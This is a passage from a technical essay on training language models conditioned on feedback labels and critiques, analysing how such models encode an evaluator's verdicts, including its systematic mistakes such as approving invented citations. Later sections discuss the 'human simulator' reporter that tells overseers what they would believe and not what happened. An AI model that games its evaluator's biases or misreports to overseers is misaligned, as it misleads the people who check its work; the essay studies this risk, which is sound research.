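Binary labels are less dangerous, because the favourable one always shifts the model towards answers that raters approve more often. Noise still weakens the effect. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters mislabel a fifth of all answers at random. Then 80% of the answers labelled "good" are right, so a perfectly trained model will be right 80% of the time when conditioned on "good", compared with 100% if the labels were accurate.

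Developers can reduce the noise by averaging several raters' scores before they assign a label, much as Paster and colleagues average over episodes. But this doesn't remove errors that the raters share. The rater from the first section who likes citations approves an invented citation every time, so there is no random variation for averaging to remove. Conditioning on that rater's approval works as the theory predicts, and the model reliably produces invented citations if they are common enough in its training data.

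### Instructions rewritten in hindsight

Schmidhuber's method attaches a command to past behaviour, and hindsight relabelling does the same with goals. Hindsight experience replay, an established version for goal-reaching agents, treats the state the agent ended up in as if it had been the goal.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, adapted this to language models as Hindsight Instruction Relabeling. The model answers a batch of questions, and a script checks the answers against a key and rewrites each instruction to match the result. The model then trains on the rewritten examples, and the cycle repeats.

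One of their test questions is how many fruits are in a list of six fruits and three musical instruments. Suppose the model is instructed to answer correctly and writes "7". The script could change the instruction to something like "give a wrong answer", which makes "7" a good example of following it. When the evaluator is a reward model, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the new instruction could be to give an answer that ranks at about 75% in the training data.

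The method adds two terms to the usual loss. One makes each answer less likely under the instructions that belong to other examples, which discourages the model from ignoring the instruction. The other keeps the answers varied. Across twelve reasoning tasks, the method averaged 68% with FLAN-T5-large, a small Google model, compared with 56% for training only on the model's correct answers and 35% for PPO.

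The comparison suggests that wrong answers are useful when the instruction marks them as wrong, but the additional terms also mattered. Without the term that keeps answers varied, accuracy on a task about geometric shapes fell from 90% to 47%. The evaluator was an answer key with almost no biases for a model to learn, so the experiment can't separate learning what is correct from learning what the evaluator marks as correct.

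*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) instead used people's preferences, putting two answers to the same question into one training example with words of feedback before each. In the paper's example, the task is to explain neural networks to a six-year-old. If one answer talked about gradient descent, another described a guessing game, and raters preferred the game, the training text would contain the question, then "Bad:" and the first answer, then "Good:" and the second. At test time the developer supplies only "Good:".

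The loss skips the feedback words, so this model, like the decision transformer, never has to predict a verdict. The two answers are often similar, so the model could do well by copying most of the first. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues randomly hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens during training.

With both answers in its context, the model can compare them directly, which a single control token doesn't allow, and this seems to have helped. People preferred the summaries from *Chain of Hindsight* to those from a model with a single label in 42% of comparisons, and the reverse in 30%. Against a model trained with PPO, the figures were 45% and 31%. But at the smallest model sizes, the method did slightly worse than ordinary finetuning.

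Liu and colleagues also tested whether fuller wording, such as "a good summary" and "a worse summary", worked better than the simple labels "Good" and "Bad". Raters called 74% of comparisons a tie, and favoured the fuller wording in 15% and the simple labels in 11%. A script had filled in the phrases from the same ratings as the labels, so they gave the model little more information about the raters' opinions.

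### Conditioning on written critiques

A critique written for one answer can contain much more information. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on such critiques and called the result a feedback-conditional policy. Their evaluator was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model.

Let x be the problem, o an answer and c a critique. The policy's training target is

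$$P(o \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p_{\text{env}}(c \mid x, o)}{\sum_{o'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(o' \mid x)\; p_{\text{env}}(c \mid x, o')},$$

where π_ref is the starting model and p_env(c | x, o) is the probability that the evaluator would write critique c about answer o. This is the gamble's formula again, with a critique in place of a return. Luo and colleagues show that for a favourable critique c⁺, the same distribution is the optimum of reinforcement learning with a reward of log p_env(c⁺ | x, o) and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A perfectly trained policy therefore favours an answer in proportion to how likely the evaluator is to give it that critique. Correctness matters only to the extent that it affects the critique.

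Developers usually can't calculate p_env, but they can ask the evaluator for critiques and train on them. The offline stage does this once:

1. Sample eight answers to each problem from the starting model.
2. Discard problems where the answers are all right or all wrong. For each remaining problem, keep one right and one wrong answer.
3. Have GPT-5-nano write feedback on each answer.
4. Put the feedback in front of the problem, between special markers, and train the model to predict the answer.

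The online stage then repeats a loop:

1. Draw a favourable critique from a pool of those collected offline, and put it in front of a problem.
2. Sample four answers.
3. Have GPT-5-nano write a new critique of each.
4. Train the model to predict each answer from its new critique.

The last step is another form of hindsight relabelling. If the model responds to a request for praise with a muddled answer, that answer becomes an example of what GPT-5-nano labels muddled.

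Despite the paper's title, the method still uses numbers. A correctness check selects the answers for the offline stage, and scores from GPT-5-nano determine which critiques enter the favourable pool. But the training loss uses only the text.

Luo and colleagues started from the open model Qwen2.5-7B and compared their method with filtering for correct answers and with GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and makes those with above-average scores more likely. The scores for GRPO also came from GPT-5-nano.

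| Training | Five maths benchmarks (%) | Three general reasoning benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Filtering | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Filtering, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline and online | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The offline policy did slightly worse than filtering, so at this stage the critiques gave no advantage over discarding the wrong answers. Most of the improvement in mathematics came from the online loop. The final result is best read as a tie with GRPO, since the margin was only 0.3 points and depended on the settings. The policy averaged 38.7 with four updates for each batch of new answers, but 35.3 with one. It reached GRPO's accuracy even though GPT-5-nano scored its answers lower.

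#### Why repetition helps, and how it goes wrong

The formula explains why the loop could be so effective. Suppose the developer always requests the same favourable critique, and each round of training fits perfectly. Every round then multiplies an answer's probability by the chance of that critique again, so after n online rounds the policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p_{\text{env}}(c^+ \mid x, o)^{\,n+1}.$$

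In the earlier example, the better action succeeded 90% of the time but made up only a tenth of the data. Conditioning once raised its share to 50%. One online round would raise it to 90%, and a second to 99%. The model would keep choosing the gamble that pays 10 after any number of rounds, because the safe action never earns the requested label. Repeating the process, as *Quark* also did, therefore pushes the model towards whatever the evaluator praises most reliably.

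Luo and colleagues saw a harmful case of this when the requested critiques mentioned concision. The model wrote shorter answers, GPT-5-nano's critiques described them favorably as concise, and training on those critiques kept making the answers shorter. The loss also became unstable. When they removed the critiques that mentioned length, answers grew steadily longer, as they also do under GRPO.

GPT-5-nano didn't have to make any mistakes for this to happen, because the short answers were concise. Mathematical problems often need long reasoning, but a request for concision sets no minimum length.

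### Obeying a critique without modelling the critic

Did the model learn to use the critiques? Luo and colleagues tested this on MATH500, a set of competition problems, by putting different critiques in front of the same questions:

| Critique in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Answers containing code (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully positive | 68.5 | 22.7 | 605 |
| Fully negative | 17.1 | 55.6 | 1,442 |
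| Correct but verbose | 61.1 | 46.3 | 722 |
| Correct, with unnecessary code | 53.9 | 74.3 | 659 |

The starting model scored 63.8%. Another version of Qwen2.5-7B, with standard instruction tuning, scored between 76% and 78% whichever critique it received. Training on critiques clearly taught the model to respond to them.

That isn't yet evidence that it models GPT-5-nano, because a language model learns the ordinary meanings of words like "verbose" and "code" in pretraining. It could write a longer solution when asked for a verbose one without having learned anything about the evaluator that criticized verbosity.

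The negative critique describes an answer as incoherent, incomplete and unfocused, but doesn't mention wrong results or code. Accuracy still fell sharply when the model was conditioned on it, and more than half the answers contained code. The model seems to have reproduced features of the answers that received such critiques, including some the critique doesn't name. It has picked up a pattern in the evaluator's feedback, but it could do this by learning a separate writing style for each kind of critique.

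Mathematics is also a poor subject for testing whether a model has learned how a critic uses a word or is relying on the word's ordinary meaning, because a competent critic will usually praise right answers and criticise wrong ones. A better test would use a critic that calls any answer with numbered steps "rigorous", whether or not the steps follow from one another. When prompted for a rigorous answer, a model that relies on the ordinary meaning would improve its reasoning, while one that has learned the critic's usage would number its steps. The second result would show that the model's probabilities reflect the critic's verdicts even where those verdicts don't match quality, but it wouldn't show whether the network has an internal variable for them.

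### Critiques of a first attempt

Work in 2026 has mostly used critiques differently. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model called DITTO to imitate how people think and talk, for example in role play. The model writes a first answer, a judge criticises it, and the model writes a second answer with the criticism in its prompt. GRPO then trains the model on both answers, so that it learns to write the better one without a critique.

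In Luo and colleagues' method, the word "verbose" describes the answer to be written, so the model should write at length, whereas in DITTO it describes a mistake in the previous answer, so the model should shorten it. Success at either task shows that the model can use a critique, but neither task requires it to predict what the critic will say next.

DITTO averaged 0.726 across ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for GRPO without critiques. It did better on eight tasks and slightly worse on two. This is good evidence that critiques help training, but weak evidence about label conditioning, because scores still determine which answers training reinforces. Sun and colleagues describe several related methods, including RLTF, which trains a model to match the second answers it writes after feedback, and ERL, which finetunes on a selection of such answers.

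In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that no formal guarantees yet exist about when verbal feedback improves learning. They also warn that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even mistaken ones. A model that followed every critique would have no use for knowing when a critic tends to be mistaken, which is one of the most valuable things it could learn about that critic. DITTO's training gives the model some reason to learn this, since following a bad critique can lead to a low score. Luo and colleagues' method treats a mistaken critique like any other label, and the model learns to write the kind of answer that received it.

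## How a label-conditioned model encodes the evaluator's verdicts

A model that numbers its steps when asked for a "rigorous" answer has learned something about how its evaluator uses the word. Bayes' rule describes exactly how much a model can learn this way. If a label-conditioned model predicts text perfectly after each label, anyone who can read its probabilities can calculate how likely the evaluator is to approve a given text.

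### From text probabilities to verdicts

Let x be a piece of text, such as an answer to a particular question, which the evaluator labels either "good" or "bad". By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{good} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{good})\,p(\text{good})}{p(x)}, \qquad p(\text{bad} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{bad})\,p(\text{bad})}{p(x)},$$

where p(good) is the share of all answers to the question that the evaluator approves. Dividing the first equation by the second removes p(x). Taking logarithms and rearranging then gives

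$$\log p(x \mid \text{good}) - \log p(x \mid \text{bad}) = \log \frac{p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{bad} \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(\text{good})}{p(\text{bad})}.$$

The left side contains only the probabilities that the model assigns to the text after each label. The right side is the log-odds that the evaluator approves this text, minus the log-odds that the evaluator approves an answer in general. So the difference between the text's two log-probabilities measures how much more likely the evaluator is to approve this text than an answer in general.

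Krause and colleagues note that *CTRL* used the same rule to guess a passage's source, by finding which control code best explained the text. With feedback labels in place of control codes, the calculation estimates the evaluator's verdict on the passage.

We can try this on the two answers from the first section. Answer A is correct but has no citation, and answer B is wrong but cites a made-up paper. The rater there always rejected A and always approved B, which would make the log-odds infinite. Suppose instead that a pool of raters prefer citations to varying degrees, so half approve A and 90% approve B. Suppose also that A and B are the only possible answers and A makes up 60% of the training data.

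| | Answer A | Answer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Approval rate | 0.5 | 0.9 | |
| Share that is this answer and approved | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Share that is this answer and rejected | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Probability after "good" | 0.455 | 0.545 | 1 |
| Probability after "bad" | 0.882 | 0.118 | 1 |

A perfectly trained model has the probabilities in the last two rows. B is 4.64 times as probable after "good" as after "bad". The overall odds of approval are 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94. Multiplying this ratio by these odds gives B odds of 9 to 1, an approval rate of 0.9. For A, the same calculation gives odds of 0.515 × 1.94 = 1, an approval rate of 0.5.

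These are the rates we started with, including the raters' mistake. An evaluator that judged only correctness would approve A every time and B never, but the training data doesn't contain that information. The better the model fits the labels, the more closely it reproduces the raters' preference for the wrong answer.

The calculation also applies to written critiques, such as those Luo and colleagues collected. Their evaluator, GPT-5-nano, could see the reference answer to each problem when it judged whether a result was correct. To encode its critiques exactly, a model would therefore need information about both which answers are right and how GPT-5-nano tends to describe them.

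### One token at a time

A language model never assigns a probability to a whole answer in one step. It has to bring the evaluator's verdicts in token by token. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the label on each token:

$$\frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \text{good})}{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})} = \frac{p(\text{good} \mid x_{\le t})}{p(\text{good} \mid x_{<t})}.$$

If writing a token raises the chance of approval by some factor, the "good" label raises that token's probability by the same factor. Suppose responses A and B are identical until B opens its citation, which raises the chance of approval from 0.66 to 0.9, a factor of 1.36. The label then raises the probability of opening the citation by the same factor, from 0.4 to 0.545.

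The approval in this formula is approval of the finished text, so the model has to behave as if it could predict the verdict from partial text. *FUDGE* (2021) uses a separate classifier to predict, from the text so far, whether the completed text will have the desired attribute, and adjusts the language model's next-token probabilities accordingly. In one example, the tenth syllable has to end a phrase. After seven syllables the word "clear" would fit the sentence, but the system writes "pretty" first so that "clear" lands on the tenth. A label-conditioned model that fits its data perfectly must produce the same effect without a separate classifier.

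Forecasts of this kind can distort writing. Krause and colleagues used a small label-conditioned model to guide a larger one, and found that text guided to be non-toxic sometimes stopped mid-sentence. They think this happened because the guide couldn't assign a high probability to a text being non-toxic until the text was over, which favored ending early. To counter this, they raised the prior probability that the text was non-toxic.

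### Where the label goes

We needed p(good), the overall rate of approval, to turn text probabilities into an approval rate. Whether the model learns p(good) depends on where developers put the label and whether the loss includes it. Developers can mask the label's token, so that the model reads it but isn't trained to predict it.

| Position of the verdict | What the loss trains the model to predict | Example |
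|---|---|---|
| Before the text, masked | The text, given the verdict | Luo and colleagues; Cui and colleagues in supervised finetuning |
| Before the text, in the loss | How common each verdict is; then the text, given the verdict | Cui and colleagues in pretraining |
| Between segments, in the loss | The verdict on the next segment; then that segment | Korbak and colleagues |
| After the text, in the loss | The text; then the verdict on it | Fan and colleagues, with appended scores |
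| After the text, which is masked | Only the verdict on the text | Critique finetuning |

#### Labels in front

When the label is masked and comes first, the model's probabilities determine only the relative odds of approval for answers to the same question. In the example, the odds are nine times as high for B as for A. The approval rates could be 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, or 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. To decide between these, we need another fact, such as how often the model writes each answer without a label.

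Cui and colleagues kept the label in the pretraining loss to let the model learn how feedback relates to documents. But the label came first, so the model had to predict it before seeing any of the document. It could therefore learn only how common each label was or, with written critiques, what the judge's critiques usually sound like. In supervised finetuning, they treated each conversation as one document and put the label in the system message, the instructions at the start. The loss skips system messages, so the model wasn't trained to predict the label at that stage.

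#### Labels between segments

Korbak and colleagues included their "good" and "bad" tokens in the loss, so the model has to predict the verdict on each sentence before seeing it. From the second sentence of a document onward, it can base that prediction on the preceding text. After three abusive sentences, for example, "bad" is a sensible guess. The objective therefore rewards the model for tracking how the evaluator would judge a document as it unfolds, at least where neighbouring sentences tend to get the same verdict.

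This meant the model could generate a "bad" token itself and then continue with a bad sentence. For toxicity and personal information, Korbak and colleagues prevented this by setting the probability of both tokens to zero during generation. For code, they blocked only "bad", let the model write "good" before each new line, and deleted those tokens afterwards.

They also left a random 1% of segments unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's general abilities. This also gave the model some practice at predicting text without a label, and those predictions provide the information missing from the masked case. If the model writes A with probability 0.6 when it has no label, 0.455 after "good" and 0.882 after "bad", the overall approval rate must be 0.66, because the weighted average of 0.455 and 0.882 is 0.6 only when "good" has a weight of 0.66.

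#### Labels at the end

Putting the label at the end of a document trains the model to judge text it has already read. Fan and colleagues compared educational-quality scores placed before and after documents, using the same data and model size. They masked the scores in front from the loss but included the scores at the end. When they prompted the model trained with scores at the end to give a two-digit score after a document, its predictions were highly accurate.

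Learning to predict the evaluator so precisely may have weakened the model in other ways. The model with two-digit scores did slightly worse on general benchmarks than one that had to predict only a single digit. Probes found information about document quality as easily or slightly more easily in the two-digit model, but found information about the topic less easily, especially in the early layers. Fan and colleagues suspect that the two-digit model overemphasized predicting scores.

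In *critique finetuning*, the model reads a question and an answer and learns to write the critique. The loss doesn't cover the answer, so this trains a judge outright. Luo and colleagues compare the method with their own by borrowing two terms from robotics. A forward dynamics model predicts what will happen after an action, while an inverse dynamics model works out which action led to a given result. If the answer o is the action and the critique c is the result, then for a problem x the training objectives are

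$$\text{critique finetuning (forward): } \log \pi(c \mid x, o), \qquad \text{feedback-conditional policy (inverse): } \log \pi(o \mid x, c).$$

Bayes' rule converts the probability of a critique given an answer into the probability of an answer given a critique, provided we know how common each answer and each critique is. An ideal model trained to predict either critiques or answers would therefore encode the same evaluator. But the two kinds of training give the network practice at different tasks, and they had different effects when Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B both ways on the same GPT-5-nano feedback. Critique finetuning reduced its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 27.0 to 9.1, while offline training of the feedback-conditional policy raised it slightly.

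Luo and colleagues attribute critique finetuning's low score to the quality of the feedback, since the method has worked well elsewhere with detailed critiques. They had told GPT-5-nano to sum up each answer in one to three sentences, using general descriptions such as "clear" or "incomplete" and not mentioning where the answer went wrong. Learning to write such summaries offers little practice in mathematics. But the benchmarks measure how well a model solves problems, so the low score doesn't show that critique finetuning produced a poor judge.

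### How closely real models follow the identity

So far we have assumed perfect training, but real models only approximate the probabilities. Small errors matter because the calculation adds up a difference at every token. If a model overestimates the log-probability of each token after "good" by 0.01, the errors add up to 2 over a 200-token answer, which multiplies the estimated odds of approval by about 7.4. An answer that half the raters would approve then appears to have an approval rate of 88%.

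Krause and colleagues had to correct for something like this. They found that dividing each log-probability by t, the number of tokens so far, made it more reliable to generate texts of varying length. Their models also learn a scale α, so the calculation raises each text probability to the power α/t:

$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c)^{\alpha/t}}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c')^{\alpha/t}}.$$

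If the probabilities were exact, the correct power would be 1, and dividing by the length would throw information away. The correction helps, which suggests that the raw probabilities exaggerate the evidence in long texts.

Getting verdicts right also reduces the training loss only slightly. Knowing a two-way label reduces the loss on a text by at most one bit on average, however long the text is. In the example with A and B, using the label perfectly reduces the loss by about 0.14 bits per answer on average. If an answer has 200 tokens with a loss of two bits each, its total loss is 400 bits, so almost all of the loss comes from things other than the evaluator's opinion.

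Krause and colleagues therefore added a second loss that directly penalised wrong verdicts from the Bayes calculation. On all three tasks, this improved classification and made the model's text fit the given label better, though it made the model somewhat worse at predicting text. In one task, the model had to write a sentence that either followed from a given sentence or contradicted it. Human judges found that the model's sentence matched the label 75.3% of the time after ordinary training, and between 79.0% and 81.8% of the time with the added loss. Ordinary label-conditioned training had evidently left the model with a less accurate implicit evaluator than it could have had.

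Even a rough implicit evaluator can be useful outside its training data. Krause and colleagues trained a model on positive and negative film reviews, then asked it to continue passages from books. It tended to turn the passages into film reviews when it wrote the text itself. But when they used only the difference between its predictions under the two labels to guide GPT-2, the result still read like a book and had the requested tone. Subtracting one label's log-probabilities from the other's cancels what the labels have in common, here the film-review style, and leaves what separates approval from disapproval.

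#### Verdicts with no evaluator behind them

In some early experiments, Krause and colleagues labeled negative reviews "positive" and positive reviews "negative". The method still worked because the model learned what the labels meant from the reviews that followed them. Using the labels with their normal meanings did help, however, since the pretrained model already associated those words with the right kind of text.

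It is even possible to do the calculation with no feedback labels at all. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) scores two answers, a₁ and a₂, to a question q by comparing how probable a language model finds each of them after a positive prompt p₊ and a negative prompt p₋:

$$R(q, a_1, a_2) = \log \frac{\pi(a_1 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_1 \mid p_-, q)} - \log \frac{\pi(a_2 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_2 \mid p_-, q)}.$$

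This score is the left side of our identity for one answer minus the left side for the other, so the overall approval rate cancels. But it can be computed even if no rater has labelled text with these prompts, and it reflects whatever the model associates with the prompts' wording.

If a label-conditioned model's labels are ordinary words such as "good", the verdicts it computes could mix the evaluator's use of the word with the meaning learned in pretraining. This is another reason to check the computed verdicts against the evaluator's real ones on a disagreement set.

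### The same verdicts in preference training

Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both leave traces of the evaluator in the models they train. These traces are closely related to the implicit evaluator of a label-conditioned model. In one case, the trained models themselves would ideally be identical.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the short proof behind this. Let ρ be the original model, π the model in training, r the reward, and π* the original model reweighted by exp(r/β). The quantity that reinforcement learning maximises can be written as

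$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*. When the reward is the logarithm of the approval rate and β is 1, π* is also the target policy of label conditioning, as Luo and colleagues showed for critiques. Either method would ideally produce a model that writes B 54.5% of the time.

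Korbak and colleagues (2022) interpret the result as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the text being optimal as the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that a strong penalty makes this update modest. Weakening the penalty by setting β to one half would raise B's share to 68%.

DPO learns from pairs of answers. Suppose each rater judges A and B independently and we keep only the cases where the rater approves exactly one of them. B is the approved answer in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of all cases and A in 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, so B wins nine comparisons out of ten. Rafailov and colleagues train on such pairs by minimising

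$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where x is now the question, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning. Each term inside the brackets is the model's implicit reward for an answer. The loss is therefore that of a classifier that predicts which answer the rater preferred. An example also counts for more when the implicit rewards put the two answers in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

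With β at 1, perfect DPO training on these comparisons would make B six times as probable as A, so the model would write B about 86% of the time, compared with 54.5% for label conditioning. But the two models encode the same preference for B. The ratio of B's probability to A's is nine times as high in the DPO model as in its original, and nine times as high in the label-conditioned model under "good" as under "bad".

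If anything, DPO trains its implicit evaluator more directly than label-conditioned training does, because DPO's loss penalises wrong predictions of the rater's choice. Label-conditioned training teaches the model to predict text, and the model's verdicts are only a by-product of that.

One advantage of labels is that they can record approval in absolute terms. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. DPO therefore can't distinguish a rater who likes both answers from one who dislikes both, but a label-conditioned model can if its training also covers how common the labels are.

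#### Superficial cues

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit reward models, whose rewards are computed from a language model's text probabilities, with reward models that use an added layer to compute rewards from the language model's internal activations. The two kinds can share the same data, loss and starting network, yet the implicit ones tended to generalise worse, especially to text unlike the training data. The main reason was that they relied more on superficial cues in the individual tokens.

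This evidence comes from reward models, and label-conditioned models might behave differently. But they too encode verdicts in the probabilities of particular tokens, so they plausibly share this weakness. A model might learn that raters reward strings that look like a surname and a year, but fail to recognise a citation in an unfamiliar format that the raters would like just as much. Its implicit evaluator would then be wrong about what the raters like as well as about quality.

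### Whether the network ever computes a verdict

Even if a label-conditioned model satisfied the identity exactly, a researcher would still calculate the approval rate of 0.9 for answer B outside the network. The researcher runs the network on B twice, once after "good" and once after "bad", and compares the resulting probabilities. The network doesn't have to produce 0.9 or have both probabilities available at once in either run.

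The network could estimate how the evaluator would react to each possible continuation and favour the promising ones, much as *FUDGE* does with its classifier. It could also learn a separate writing pattern for each label. Both networks would assign the same probability to every text, so the identity can't be used to distinguish them. A single estimate might be more compact when the evaluator's verdicts depend on combinations of many features, but the loss doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

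When the label comes at the end, the network has to output the verdict at a known position, so its activations there must contain the verdict. But the text is already finished by then, and the verdict may not have influenced it. A label at the front can influence every token, but the network doesn't have to compute the verdict. The tokens that Korbak and colleagues placed between sentences come closest to combining prediction with influence, because the model predicts a verdict and then writes the next sentence with that verdict in its context. When they blocked both tokens during generation, the model could no longer output a verdict and condition the next sentence on it.

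## When a model learns the rater's opinion apart from the quality being rated

By the Bayes identity, a label-conditioned model that fits its data perfectly encodes whatever the evaluator's verdicts depend on. If the evaluator never made mistakes, a model could fit the labels by learning about quality alone. Learning more than quality improves the fit only if the evaluator makes mistakes that follow a pattern.

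### Mistakes with and without a pattern

Consider a more competent version of the rater who likes citations. This rater approves every correct answer and rejects wrong ones, except that a citation in a wrong answer is enough to win approval. Suppose the training data looks like this:

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | good |
| Wrong, without a citation | 40% | bad |
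| Wrong, with a citation | 10% | good |

We can measure how much a model has left to learn in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. If an event has probability p, the uncertainty about whether it happens is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The rater approves 60% of answers, so before reading an answer we are uncertain about its label by H(0.6) = 0.971 bits. Now suppose we can tell whether it is correct. The label of a correct answer is certain. The rater approves one wrong answer in five, so the uncertainty that remains is

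$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times H(0.2) = 0.361 \text{ bits}.$$

If we also know about the rater's weakness for citations, we can predict every label. Correctness therefore accounts for 0.610 of the 0.971 bits of uncertainty, and the rater's weakness accounts for the other 0.361.

Another rater might also approve a fifth of wrong answers, but by clicking the wrong button at random. Knowing whether an answer is correct again leaves 0.361 bits of uncertainty about the rating, but nothing else in the text can reduce it. The best possible prediction is that the rater will approve a correct answer for certain and a wrong one with probability 0.2, so a model of this rater needs only a model of correctness and an error rate.

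One in six of the answers that each rater labels "good" is wrong. The random rater's mistakes look like any other wrong answers, but the citation rater's all contain citations. Mistakes can also have a cause that the text doesn't show. If a rater gets careless late in the day, for example, the errors look random to the model unless the label includes the time.

Real evaluators make systematic mistakes. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) had two language models grade answers out of 10, before and after the answers were rewritten in informal language with the same content. The graders were explicitly told to ignore writing style. Informal language still lowered essay grades by 1.90 points with Llama 3.3 70B and 1.20 points with Qwen 2.5 72B. The Llama penalty varied little between essays, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 points. A model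 trained on these grades could predict them better by learning that the grader marks down informal language. In mathematics and programming, the style penalties were mostly close to zero, so a model would have much less grading bias to learn.

There is also some evidence that networks respond differently to errors that follow a pattern than to errors that don't. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The study added up the probabilities a model assigned to the correct solution and to every wrong solution the error generator could produce, then measured the correct solution's share of that total. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

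When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters, though smaller models did not favour the correct solution. When the errors all followed one false rule, the share was 48.8%, so the model did not favour it either. In another experiment, with models of up to 3 billion parameters, the error in each problem depended on a single digit that the model could see. The correct share fell to between 43% and 45%, compared with 54% to 57% for unpredictable errors. The models may have become less confident in the correct solution rather than more inclined towards the false one, and their training text had no feedback labels. Still, the results suggest that ordinary training filters out some random error but not error that a model can predict.

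### What a third of a bit is worth

A third of a bit is less than a thousandth of the 400-bit loss in the earlier example of a 200-token answer, so a network could predict text almost as well without modeling the rater's weakness.

However, the gain is concentrated at the point where a wrong answer either cites something or doesn't. A model that has learned only about correctness gives a citation there a probability of 0.2, whatever the label. A model that has also learned about the rater's weakness gives it a probability of 1 after "good" and 0 after "bad". This saves an average of 0.722 bits per wrong answer, and half of the answers are wrong.

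In a million labelled answers, the rater makes the same mistake 100,000 times, and the total saving is 361,000 bits, or about 45 kilobytes. Storing the rule that this rater approves wrong answers with citations should take far less than that. Each example that fits the rule also pushes the weights in a similar direction, so a small effect can build up over training. With the random rater, a network could reduce the loss further only by memorising which answers were mislabelled, which wouldn't help on new text.

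A model gains much less from learning rare weaknesses. If the rater wrongly approved one answer in a thousand instead of one in ten, learning the pattern would save only about 0.01 bits per label. A large dataset might still make this worthwhile, but a few thousand labels probably wouldn't.

Training may not find the gain that this arithmetic shows is possible. In Krause and colleagues' models, for example, ordinary training left some of the available gain unused. Comparing the saving with the information needed to store a rule doesn't reliably predict what training will find either. Krestnikov tested whether models resist false rules more when the rules take more information to store. The correct share fell from 55.6% for a rule with one stored constant to 51.3% for a rule with 64, whereas this reasoning predicts a rise.

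### The human simulator

A well-known argument in AI safety centres on the idea that when labels contain mistakes, training favours a model of the person who made them. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a security camera will show, and its reporter uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to judge.

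Two kinds of reporter could do well in this training. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. A *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers match whenever people can tell what happened. But if a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a fake image, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

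If a person mislabels even one training example in a way the simulator can predict, the simulator gets a lower loss by copying the mistake. Christiano and colleagues focus on the case where people make no mistakes, and find that the problem remains. The two reporters then have the same loss, so the outcome depends on which one the training process favours.

They do discuss how much error a training method could tolerate. A method that favours the direct translator when the labels are perfect should still favour it when very few are wrong. For example, if the method needs only 10,000 labels, it can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The citation rater would get about 1,000 of those 10,000 labels wrong.

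Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the problem. The loss could penalise an answer only when people are confident it is wrong, and an AI critic could point out how a human judgment might be mistaken. Developers could also look for the few examples that push training most strongly towards the simulator, and relabel or discard them. This last method would be difficult with the citation rater, because its mistakes make up a tenth of the data.

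The argument also applies to label-conditioned training, with some changes. The reporter has to output a judgment, much like a model that predicts a label placed after the text. A model with the label in front has to write text that a person would judge favourably. In both cases, a model achieves the lowest loss by accounting for the person's mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues make a worst-case argument. They look for any plausible situation in which a training method would fail, and don't estimate how often that would happen. They show that good performance on human labels can't rule out a human simulator, but they don't show that training usually produces one.

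### Three reasons it might not happen

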